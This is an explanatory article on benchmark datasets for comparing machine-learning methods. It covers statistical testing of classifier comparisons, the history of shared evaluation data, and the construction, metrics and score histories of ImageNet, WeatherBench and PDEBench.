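# Benchmark datasets for comparing machine-learning methods: lessons from ImageNet, WeatherBench and PDEBench

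## What a benchmark dataset is and how it compares methods

A benchmark dataset is a shared collection of data with a fixed task and scoring formula, which researchers use to compare machine-learning methods. Because everyone uses the same data and formula, differences in score should come from the methods. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, served this purpose for image recognition through the 2010s. WeatherBench does the same for global weather forecasting, and PDEBench for machine-learning programs that simulate physical systems governed by differential equations.

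Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, name four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, data split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Many benchmarks also supply the scores of a few reference methods. Machine-learning researchers now judge a new method largely by whether it beats the best earlier score on a recognised benchmark, and the practice has spread to meteorology, medicine, materials science and sociology.

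### Training and scoring a model

A program can learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs without anyone writing the rule by hand. The program contains many adjustable values, called parameters, and the researcher supplies photographs labelled with the right answer. A training procedure runs each photograph through the program, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the result is a trained model, and the photographs used to train it are the training data. The method consists of the program's design, the training procedure and its settings. One method can produce many different models because training usually starts from random parameter values.

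A good score on the training data is weak evidence that a program will do well on new photographs. A program that stored every training photograph with its answer would score 100 percent on those photographs and do no better than guessing on any others. Duda and Hart called the mistake of scoring a program this way "testing on the training data" in a 1973 textbook, which Hardt and Recht (2021) quote in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. To avoid it, researchers hold some data back from training and compute the score on that data.

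One held-back set is usually not enough. Researchers have to make choices that training doesn't settle, such as the size of the program, the size of each parameter shift and when to stop. They do this by training several versions and comparing them on validation data. The winning version's score is partly luck, since among many versions one will happen to suit those particular photographs. The final score therefore comes from a third set, the test data, which should not have been used to fit the model or choose between versions. Statistics textbooks advise researchers to leave the test data untouched until the very end, but with a benchmark, thousands of people score their models on the same published test set.

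The metric is the formula that turns predictions into a score. For most metrics one computes an error for each test example and averages:

average error = (1/n) × [error on example 1 + … + error on example n]

For the cat-and-dog program, the error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and accuracy is one minus the average error. A weather forecast isn't simply right or wrong, so forecasters average the squared differences between, for example, the predicted and reference temperatures, then take the square root.

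Researchers want to know a model's error on all the examples it might meet, of which the test data are a sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify generalizing from the sample: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed source, and there are enough of them. Photographs can come close to being independent draws, but weather data cannot, because each day's weather resembles the previous day's. For such data, statisticians rely on weaker assumptions, for instance that the general pattern stays stable over time.

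### Two classifiers and 1,000 images

Suppose classifier A is the baseline, the reference method whose score a new method has to beat, and classifier B is the new method. Both label the same 1,000 test images. A gets 800 right and B gets 820, so their accuracies are 80.0 and 82.0 percent. B appears above A on a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by score.

Another 1,000 images from the same source would have given slightly different counts. The standard error measures this variation, and for an accuracy p on n images it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A it is about 1.3 percentage points, so A's accuracy on all images of this kind probably lies between 77.5 and 82.5 percent. The range for B is 79.6 to 84.4 percent. The overlap between these ranges does not by itself make the comparison undecided, because A and B were tested on the same images. It would be undecided if they had been tested on separate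 sets, since the standard error of the difference would then be about 1.75 points and B's lead could be anything from −1.4 to 5.4 points.

But A and B faced the same images, so an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and much of the luck cancels. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, set out the arithmetic for two versions of a language model, and it holds for any two classifiers. Only the images on which exactly one classifier is right carry information about which is better. If d is the share of such images and g the gap in accuracy, the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n). Here are two ways in which the same pair of scores could have come about:

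| | A and B disagree rarely | A and B disagree often |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 770 | 720 |
| Only A right | 30 | 80 |
| Only B right | 50 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 100 |
| Standard error of B's lead | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% range for B's lead | 0.3 to 3.7 points | −0.6 to 4.6 points |

The statistician Quinn McNemar proposed a test for this situation in 1947. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts of images that only one classifier got right, divided by their sum. In the left column this gives 20²/80 = 5.0. Two equally accurate classifiers would produce a value at least that large about 2.5 percent of the time, so B's lead is statistically significant at the customary 5 percent threshold. In the right column the result is 20²/180 = 2.2, which chance would produce about 14 percent of the time. A leaderboard that lists only accuracies would show 80.0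 and 82.0 in both cases, so telling them apart requires the results for each image.

Small test sets can also miss real differences between methods and exaggerate the ones they detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) illustrates this by simulating a true gap of 2 points. With 500 test items, McNemar's test detected the gap only about a quarter of the time, and the detected gaps averaged about 4 points. With 2,000 items, the detection rate rose to nearly 80 percent and the exaggeration almost vanished.

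The discussion so far treats A and B as finished models. A claim about the methods behind them needs more evidence, because retraining either one from a different random start would give a slightly different model and a different score. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, cites work from 2021 in which many claims of record performance in language and vision failed once the researchers accounted for this variation.

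Statistical tools for comparing methods are old, yet few benchmarks use them. In the sample of language-model benchmarks behind *Measuring what Matters* (2025), only 16.0 percent used any statistical testing. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) partly accepts the objection that experienced researchers already know how noisy rankings are, since Janez Demšar made the case for proper statistical comparison in 2006, but argues that this knowledge has not changed the practice.

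### From speech recognition to MNIST

The practice of comparing methods on shared data goes back at least to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people onto punch cards. Highleyman mailed a copy to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who fitted a method to 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. This may have been the first split of this kind. Bledsoe's method got about 60 percent of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and got 41.7 percent wrong. Hardt and Recht, who tell this story, think fewer than twenty copies of the cards circulated.

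The practice took hold in the 1980s as a way to win research funding. Government agencies had grown wary of artificial intelligence after it delivered less than its researchers had promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, won support for speech recognition by tying it to measurement, with shared recordings, a common test, and a score that funders could follow from year to year. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, judge that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Researchers now call this the common task method, or common task framework.

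The rules for one of its early rounds are set out in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987). The data were recordings of people reading sentences aloud, about half for training and the rest for testing. The organisers had planned on 1,200 test sentences for each type of system, but cut this to 100 because computers were slow. (With 100 sentences, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way.) The two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, received the test recordings in the last week of February. The scoring rules covered even apostrophes and hyphens, and a sentence counted as right only if every word was right, with none added or dropped. A system could not raise its score by skipping hard sentences, because the percentage was calculated over all the test sentences.

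Pallett's rules also forbade the contractors to tune their systems by repeated runs on the test sentences, but allowed reruns to show the effect of changes such as a different grammar or algorithm. Pallett wrote that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material", which limited the recordings' later usefulness. The test sentences could also influence the systems through their grammars. All the sentences came from one list of 2,200 that both contractors had, and some of the grammars in use had been fitted to that list, including the test sentences.

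Kenneth Church recalled that under the programme, researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour. TIMIT, a DARPA-funded set of 6,300 recorded utterances from 630 speakers, came out on CD-ROM in 1988, already split into training and test sets. Around the same time David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting small datasets and offering them for download, and the collection became the UCI repository. By 1995 some people were complaining that the repository let researchers publish dull papers about tiny improvements.

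MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from 1998, is the best known of the small benchmarks. Its digits came from a collection by the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees had written that collection's training digits, and high-school students had written its test digits, which were harder to read. MNIST's creators mixed digits from both groups so that the training and test data would be similar, and kept 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), who reconstructed the procedure in *Cold Case*, suspect that the test set is this small because a larger one was annoyingly slow to handle.

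Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal web page. In February 1999, a plain linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0 percent, and the best entry, a combination of several small neural networks, had 0.7 percent. That difference is large enough to rank the two confidently. The ranking at the top is less certain because the next-best entries had 0.8 percent error, a difference of about ten images in 10,000. By McNemar's test, a difference of ten is significant only if there are at most 26 images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The page gave no image-by-image results, so readers can't check this. Current methods reach about 99.87 percent accuracy on MNIST, and researchers regard it as solved.

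### Ranking, accuracy and usefulness

People draw at least three conclusions from a table of scores, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that B is better than A. For images from the same source, the paired test above provides most of the evidence needed for this ranking. Most readers want the ranking to hold on other images too, but no calculation on the original test set can show whether it does.

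The absolute claim, that B labels 82 percent of images correctly, depends heavily on which images are used. On a set with more blurred photographs or rarer animals, A might fall to 67 percent and B to 70, so B would still rank first but its accuracy would be 12 points lower. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a sentence like "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" cannot be true or false at all, because the number changes so much with the data. That seems too strong for a claim that names its source of images, but it is a fair criticism of how people usually quote such figures.

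A further claim is that B is useful, meaning that someone with a job to do should choose it. Freiesleben and Zezulka would want to know whether the score tracks what the user gains, whether B treats subgroups fairly, and whether its wide use would do harm. Cost and speed matter too. The 1987 speech tests had a live part, in which visitors read 30 sentences to each system and were supposed to wait for it to recognise one before reading the next. The systems got through three to five sentences in half an hour. A system that slow would be of no use in conversation even if it got every word right, which is presumably why the rules also asked for response times.

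In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, and that absolute scores do not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt limits this argument to single-task benchmarks. When a benchmark averages over many tasks, as is common for language models, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

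Any of these conclusions can go wrong because the comparison was unfair to begin with. The main threats are:

- Researchers tune the new method carefully and give the baseline little or no tuning.
- Information reaches a model that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. This is leakage.
- A different metric, applied to the same predictions, puts the methods in a different order.
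- Researchers adjust their methods to one fixed test set for years, and some of the gains vanish on fresh data.

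## How ImageNet, WeatherBench and PDEBench were built

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on where the makers got their data, how they split them, what they scored and which reference methods they supplied. ImageNet, WeatherBench and PDEBench differ on each of these points, mostly because people determine the right answer for a photograph, a weather map and a fluid simulation in very different ways.

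### ImageNet

ImageNet began in 2009 as a database of photographs meant to cover most of the nouns in English. Its makers took the nouns from WordNet, which groups synonyms into concepts and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts. The benchmark is much smaller and comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the concepts as classes. The organisers settled the classification data in 2012, and a model "trained on ImageNet" has usually been trained on those data, as Hardt and Recht point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*.

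The ImageNet challenge followed an older competition, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010. A small team could label that many images by hand, but the first ImageNet challenge had 1,461,406 and required a different procedure.

The ImageNet team collected candidate images by entering each concept's synonyms into several image search engines. Because an engine returns at most a few hundred to a thousand results, they also added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then checked the results. Each worker saw a set of candidate photographs with the definition of one concept and marked the ones that contained it. Several workers voted on each image. For each concept, at least ten people voted on an initial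 sample, and their agreement determined how many votes the remaining images needed. For example, images of Burmese cats might need five votes, while images of cats in general might need fewer.

Under this procedure, workers only confirmed that a photograph contained the object that had been searched for. One validation image shows a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, but its only label is "computer mouse". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) note that the search query typically determined the label, which often doesn't name the most prominent object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, an accuracy of 99.7 percent, whereas Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12 percent of the validation labels are wrong.

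The choice of classes also shapes the score. In 2010 the organisers drew concepts at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they replaced 321 classes, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody could draw a box around the object. In 2012 they swapped 90 classes for dog breeds, to test fine distinctions. This brought the number of breeds to 120, about one class in eight, so a model that can't tell terriers apart scores lower. No class is a subcategory of another.

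The 1,281,167 training images came directly from the database, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. For validation and testing, the organisers collected new images in the same way and divided them at random into 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). The size of these sets keeps sampling error small. A model that classifies 80 percent of 50,000 images correctly has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points on a set of 1,000.

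The official score was the top-5 error. A model could name up to five classes for each image, and the answer counted as right if the given label was among them:

top-5 error = share of test images whose label is not among the model's five guesses

The ImageNet organisers chose top-5 error, which allows a model five guesses per image, because each image has only one label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a model allowed one guess could name the apple and be marked wrong. The organisers also computed top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, and a hierarchical error, which penalises confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5. Researchers have since returned to top-1 because it is stricter and separates good models more clearly,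 but it can again penalise a model for naming an unlabelled object that is in the image.

The organisers published the test images without their labels. Teams uploaded their predictions to a server, which returned a score, and could submit at most twice a week. Between November 2014 and May 2015, a team at the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times, including more than 40 times in five days of March. The organisers ruled that the team's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. ImageNet's notice of June 2015 describes two advantages of submitting so often. A team can pick the best of many nearly identical models by test score, which gives a small but possibly significant lead, and it can use the test data to choose which line of research to pursue. The team apologised for what it called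 a mistake.

The hidden test set has since fallen out of use, although its server is still open, according to ImageNet's challenge page, with the same limit of two submissions a week. Researchers use the validation set instead, because its labels are public and they can score a model on their own computers as often as they like. Volkov and colleagues call top-1 accuracy on the validation set the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. A published ImageNet score therefore normally comes from images that the organisers meant for tuning. Unless researchers set aside some of the training images for choosing their settings, they use the same 50,000 photographs to choose which version of a model to keep and to measure its accuracy.

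The ImageNet competition had no fixed reference method, so entrants compared their results with each other's and with those of earlier winners. The 2010 winner, a team from the company NEC, fed hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures to a fairly simple classifier. Random guessing gives a very low baseline, since five guesses among 1,000 classes include the correct one 0.5 percent of the time.

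### Reanalysis and WeatherBench

Scoring a weather forecast requires a record of the weather everywhere and at every hour. Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere only at scattered places and times, so meteorologists fill the gaps with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines the measurements with a physical model of the atmosphere.

WeatherBench uses ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF builds the record in 12-hour windows. For each window, a physics-based forecast that starts from the end of the previous window provides a first guess, which is then adjusted to fit the window's observations, a step called data assimilation. The adjusted state goes into the record and also starts the forecast for the next window. ERA5 has hourly values on a grid of about 31 km, at 137 heights,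 from 1940 to about five days ago (Hersbach, 2023, *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*). The physical model is the 2016 version of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which ECMWF uses for its daily forecasts. Because the whole record uses that version, changes over the decades can't come from changes in software, though they can still come from better observations.

ERA5 is more accurate for some quantities than for others, and its rainfall sometimes differs a lot from what rain gauges measured. It also draws on observations from up to nine hours after the moment it describes, which no forecaster could have had at the time. The centre has started producing ERA6, which Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to supersede ERA5 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*). A benchmark that moves to ERA6 will have slightly different right answers, so old scores will need recomputing.

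Before the first WeatherBench appeared in 2020, a handful of groups had trained neural networks to forecast global weather, but nobody could compare their results. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work. One group had used the ERA5 reanalysis on a very coarse grid and tested on ten months. Others had treated the output of simplified climate models as reality. Another had used a different reanalysis and covered only the northern hemisphere.

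WeatherBench gave every model the same data, ERA5 from 1979 to 2018. In raw form, a single variable at a single height takes up almost 700 gigabytes, so WeatherBench interpolated the data onto coarser grids. It scored forecasts on the coarsest grid, which has 32 by 64 points. These are about 626 km apart at the equator, and mainland France would have about two of them. Re-scoring some of the reference forecasts on finer grids changed the scores by less than 1 percent, presumably because the chosen quantities vary smoothly over long distances.

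WeatherBench uses 2017 and 2018 for testing and leaves all earlier years for training and validation. A random split, like ImageNet's, would have put adjacent days in both the training and test sets, and the weather on adjacent days is similar, so models would have been tested on weather close to what they had trained on. For the same reason, Rasp and colleagues recommend validating on one long continuous period (they used 2016). The 40 years contain about 350,000 hourly maps, but only about 15,000 distinct weather situations if a new one arises once a day, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs.

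WeatherBench scores forecasts of two quantities, three and five days ahead. One is the temperature at the height where the air pressure is 850 hectopascals (hPa), about 1.5 km up, which is usually high enough to escape the daily cycle of heating and cooling near the ground. The other is the geopotential at 500 hPa. Dividing it by the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², gives the height at which the pressure has dropped to 500 hPa, around 5.5 km. A map of that height shows the large areas of high and low pressure that steer the weather, and forecasters have long used it to judge global models.

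The metric is the root-mean-square error with a weight for latitude:

RMSE = average over all forecasts of √( average over grid points of L × (forecast − ERA5)² )

L is the cosine of the point's latitude, divided by the average cosine over all rows of the grid. Without L, the polar regions would count far too much, because grid points are closer together near the poles. L is about 1.57 at the equator, 0.79 at 60 degrees, and close to zero beside the poles.

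Rasp and colleagues supplied more reference methods than is usual. These are their errors for the 500 hPa geopotential, in m²/s²:

| Reference method | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Operational IFS (the centre's actual forecasts) | 154 | 334 |
| IFS on a 210 km grid (T63) | 268 | 463 |
| IFS on a 310 km grid (T42) | 489 | 743 |
| Simple neural network, one jump to the target day | 626 | 757 |
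| Linear regression, one jump to the target day | 693 | 783 |
| Weekly climatology (the average for that week of the year) | 816 | 816 |
| Persistence (no change from today) | 936 | 1,033 |
| Simple neural network, repeated 6-hour steps | 1,114 | 1,559 |

An error of 154 is about 16 metres in the height of the pressure surface, and 816 is about 83 metres. Weekly climatology involves no forecasting, so a method that can't beat it is not useful. The neural network clearly beat it at three days but only narrowly at five. When the network instead predicted six hours ahead and took its own output as the next input, its errors compounded and after 20 steps were about twice those of climatology.

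The network was deliberately simple, with five layers and 313,858 parameters, and its only inputs were the two quantities it had to predict. Its error at three days was four times that of the operational IFS. Compared with IFS on a 310 km grid, it came close at five days and did better on temperature, with errors of 2.87 and 3.37 degrees against 3.09 and 3.83. Reporting only that temperature result would have been accurate but misleading, because the operational IFS was much better and, as Rasp and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had tuned IFS to run on such coarse grids. They included the coarse versions because their computing needs are closer to those of a neural network. A ten-day operational forecast took about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores, while one on a 210 km grid took about eight minutes on 36.

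### WeatherBench 2

The first version of WeatherBench was out of date within three years. By then, machine-learning models such as Pangu-Weather and GraphCast used quarter-degree grids and had begun to rival physical forecasts. In *WeatherBench 2*, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) moved the test year to 2020, with two forecasts a day, or 732 in all. They chose 2020 because it was recent, many of the new models had forecasts for it, and later years stayed free for independent checks. The relative differences between models were much the same when scored on 2018.

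Before scoring, WeatherBench 2 averages every forecast and the reference data onto a 1.5-degree grid (about 167 km at the equator), which the World Meteorological Organization also uses. This keeps a coarse model from scoring worse only because of its resolution. It also means a fine-grained model gets no credit for small-scale detail, though Rasp and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that such detail has no value.

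The new version has eight headline quantities, among them wind, humidity, rainfall and the temperature two metres above the ground. It also scores probabilities. Small errors in the starting state of the atmosphere grow quickly, so forecasting centres run their models many times from slightly different starting points. The set of runs, called an ensemble, shows the range of weather that might follow. The first WeatherBench could only score a single forecast. WeatherBench 2 adds the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

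CRPS = average distance between the forecast values and the outcome − ½ × average distance between two forecast values drawn at random

CRPS is the average distance between the forecast values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives equal chances to 8 and 12 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 12, the first average is 2 degrees. Two random draws differ by 4 degrees half the time and by 0 otherwise, so the second average is also 2, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1 degree. A second forecaster who said 10 would score 2. Had the outcome been 10, the first forecaster would still score 1 and the second would score 0. Over many forecasts, the forecaster whose stated probabilities match how often things happen gets the best average score. For a single forecast without probabilities, CRPS is the absolute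 error.

The physical reference methods are the single high-resolution IFS forecast (HRES), which ran on a 9 km grid, and the 50-member IFS ensemble, both on its own and as an average of its members. Another, included only for fairness, is a set of past forecasts that the European centre had rerun with the older IFS version that produced ERA5, starting each from ERA5. These forecasts start from and are scored against the same data as a typical machine-learning model, so a gap between the two reflects the forecasting rather than the setup.

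WeatherBench 2 fixes what to predict but gives participants more freedom than its predecessor did, letting them choose their inputs, training years and resolution. Its makers think those choices matter as much as the network, and they describe it as a benchmark for entire forecast systems, so it can't settle which network design is best. GraphCast, for example, used data at 37 heights on a quarter-degree grid and trained for four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips. An earlier model of a similar design, by Ryan Keisler, used 13 heights on a one-degree grid and trained for five and a half days on one graphics processor. If GraphCast has the lower error, any of those differences could be the reason. This doesn't matter to someone choosing a forecast to rely on, but someone deciding which architecture to develop further needs an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

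### Differential equations and PDEBench

PDEBench deals with physical systems whose behaviour follows from a partial differential equation. Such an equation doesn't state what a quantity is. It states how fast the quantity changes at each point, given how it varies in the neighbourhood. The simplest one in PDEBench, the advection equation, describes something that drifts along with a steady flow, such as dye in a canal:

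∂u/∂t + β × ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u is the concentration of dye, x the position along the canal, t the time and β the speed of the water. The first term is how fast the concentration changes at a fixed spot, and ∂u/∂x is how steeply it rises downstream. Suppose the water moves at 0.4 metres per second and the concentration rises by 5 units per metre. Cleaner water then arrives from upstream, so the concentration at a fixed spot falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2 units per second.

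This equation has an exact solution. The pattern of dye slides along unchanged, so the concentration at the 10-metre mark after 5 seconds equals the initial concentration at the 8-metre mark. Most equations of practical interest have no such formula, so engineers use a numerical solver instead. A simple one divides the canal into 1-metre cells and moves forward one second at a time. If a cell has a concentration of 20 and its upstream neighbour has 15, the cell's new value is 20 − 0.4 × (20 − 15) = 18. The solver does this for every cell, then repeats this for each following second.

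This calculation introduces some error and takes a lot of arithmetic. Each step blends a cell with its neighbour, so a sharp edge in the dye gradually smears out. Smaller cells reduce the smearing but require smaller time steps, because the calculation becomes unstable if the water crosses more than one cell per step. In three dimensions, halving the cell size means eight times as many cells and twice as many steps.

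A surrogate model can reduce this computing time. Researchers run the solver many times and train a neural network on the results to predict the next state of the system from the preceding ones. Training is slow, but each prediction then takes a fraction of a second. Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues (2022), in *PDEBENCH*, timed some surrogates against their solvers and found the surrogates far faster, though they say the fairness of the comparison is debatable.

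PDEBench consists entirely of data generated by solvers. Its 35 datasets cover 11 equations, or eight if the one-, two- and three-dimensional versions of an equation are counted together. Besides advection, they include Burgers' equation, in which waves steepen into shocks; the shallow-water equations, which describe floods and tsunamis; and the Navier–Stokes equations for liquids and gases. There are more datasets than equations because most equations appear with several settings, such as different viscosities. Each sample in a dataset is one simulation from a different random starting state.

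Larger simulations take more computation, so PDEBench has fewer of them. The one-dimensional datasets have 10,000 samples each, most of the two-dimensional ones have 1,000, and the three-dimensional gas simulations have 100. Takamoto and colleagues trained on 90 percent of the samples and tested on the other 10 percent, which leaves ten test samples for the three-dimensional gas simulations. They describe using the same 10 percent for validation and testing, so the data have no separate final test set of the kind textbooks recommend.

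Some of the test samples also closely resemble the training samples. The shallow-water dataset consists of 1,000 simulations of a circular column of water collapsing in a square basin, which differ only in the column's radius, from 0.3 to 0.7. That range spans about ten cells on the benchmark's 128 × 128 grid, so every test case is almost identical to one of the 900 training runs. A low error is therefore evidence that a network can interpolate between collapses of slightly different sizes, but little evidence that it can predict floods.

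PDEBench has eight metrics, because Takamoto and colleagues think that the RMSE alone misses errors that matter in physics, especially in turbulent flow. The first three are the RMSE, a normalised RMSE and the largest error at any point. The fourth measures the error in the total of a quantity that should stay constant, such as mass, and the fifth measures the error at the edges of the domain. The last three measure the error separately at long, medium and short wavelengths, which shows whether a model gets the broad pattern right but loses the fine structure.

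The normalised RMSE is the easiest to compare across equations:

nRMSE = √( sum of (prediction − solver)² ) / √( sum of solver² )

A model that always predicted zero would score exactly 1, so anything above 1 is worse than no prediction.

The reference methods are three kinds of neural network. The U-Net, originally a design for medical images, processes the picture at several resolutions at once. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) breaks the state into waves and learns how each wave should change. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) doesn't learn from simulations. It trains on a single case until its output satisfies the equation and the starting conditions as closely as possible. These are some of their normalised errors:

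| Dataset | U-Net | FNO | PINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection, slow flow (speed 0.1) | 0.050 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 |
| Advection, fast flow (speed 4) | 0.024 | 0.0067 | 0.77 |
| Burgers' equation, low viscosity | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.39 |
| Shallow water | 0.083 | 0.0044 | 0.017 |
| Two reacting chemicals, 2D | 0.84 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| Steady flow through porous material | 0.033 | 0.064 | – |
| Gas without viscosity, 2D | 0.66 | 0.28 | – |

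The FNO usually has the lowest error, but the U-Net has a lower error on flow through porous material. Takamoto and colleagues conclude that no single model suits every problem. The gas simulations were hard for both, and an error of 0.28 would be far too large for most engineering purposes.

The columns are not fully comparable. The PINN has to be trained again for each case, so its scores are averages over ten cases per dataset, while the other two models were tested on up to 1,000 cases they had not seen. The PINN's column has missing scores because it needed too much memory for the larger gas simulations and can't handle the porous-material problem. The FNO kept the settings from its original publication, and the U-Net followed largely the same schedule with one change that made it more stable, so part of the difference between their scores may come from training rather than design.

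### What counts as the right answer, and who the rival is

Several paid workers saw each ImageNet photograph next to a search term, and the term became the photograph's label if they agreed that it matched. Because the labels are human judgements, a model can lose points for a correct answer, for example when it recognises a snake that the workers mistook for a nearly identical species.

WeatherBench scores forecasts against ERA5, which comes from a physical model corrected with observations. This favours machine-learning models that train on ERA5 and start from it, because they learn its biases. The operational IFS starts from a different estimate of the current weather, the operational analysis, so scoring it against ERA5 gives it an error at hour zero. For nearly all the headline quantities, WeatherBench 2 therefore scores IFS against the operational analysis and most of the machine-learning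 models against ERA5. This seems better than scoring both against ERA5, but it makes small differences between them hard to interpret.

PDEBench has the cleanest data of the three. The solver gives a value at every point, and anyone can generate a fresh test set. But the data are only as accurate as the solver. PDEBench uses a numerical approximation even for the advection equation, whose exact solution is known, so a network that found the exact solution would still show a small error. A network that matches the solver will match a real fluid only if the equation and the grid are good enough for that fluid.

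The benchmarks differ as much in the existing methods available for comparison as in their data. When ImageNet appeared, no method could recognise 1,000 kinds of object well, so a new method had only to beat other recent attempts. Weather forecasting had decades of physics-based work behind it, and the first WeatherBench included physics-based forecasts among its reference methods, so readers could see how far neural networks trailed them. Simulation has equally mature methods, but PDEBench uses a numerical solver's output as the correct answers. The solver's error is zero by definition, so no neural network can beat it on accuracy, and the accuracy table compares the networks only with one another. A network can beat the solver only on speed, and the solver's running time depends on how fine a grid its user chooses.

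## What happened to scores after each benchmark appeared

ImageNet has the longest record of the three benchmarks. Its yearly competition ran from 2010 to 2017, and the winning top-5 error fell every year. The figures below come from the organisers' published results and, for the last three years, the chart in ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
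| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Neural network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Neural networks |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | Neural networks |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.6% | Neural networks |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | Neural networks |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.3% | Neural networks |

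The organisers changed some of the classes in 2011 and 2012, so the first three rows are not strictly comparable. The classes and data then stayed the same, and the winning error fell by a factor of seven from 2012 to 2017.

### The jump of 2012

The largest drop in ImageNet error, more than nine percentage points, came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a network that became known as AlexNet. Earlier winners had trained only a classifier on top of hand-designed features, whereas AlexNet learned its features directly from the pixels. It was a convolutional neural network with about 60 million parameters. Such a network slides many small filters across the image and learns what each filter should respond to.

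In his lecture slides *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the computer scientist Ludwig Schmidt dates the basic idea to the late 1980s and lists what the Toronto team added. They trained on graphics processors, enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any one part. Each addition raised accuracy by zero to two points, so no single one explains the jump. Krizhevsky had also built a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, with 50,000 tiny images in ten classes, and had worked on fast network code for it before spending a year tuning the larger network on ImageNet.

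The runner-up in 2012, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 25.8 percent with which the Xerox team had won in 2011. Xerox entered again in 2012 and got 27.1 percent. Scores may have worsened partly because the organisers had just replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart, but there is no sign that the older approach was still improving quickly.

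Within a year, the vast majority of teams in the ImageNet competition were using convolutional networks. The competition drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and Schmidt counts 84 in 2016.

Chance can't explain the order of the top ImageNet entries. The organisers resampled the test images thousands of times to see how much each score would vary, and found that AlexNet's error lay between 16.0 and 16.8 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, against 25.7 to 26.7 for the runner-up. The winner's lead was also significant by this standard in 2013 and 2014. Even in 2017, when the top two entries had errors of 2.25 and 2.48 percent, the gap was about 230 images in 100,000, more than three times its standard error. Some of the later gains could still be due to test-set overfitting, which can only be determined by testing on new images.

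### The human error of 5.1 percent

People often quote 5.1 percent as the human error rate on ImageNet. It is the score of one person on 1,500 images.

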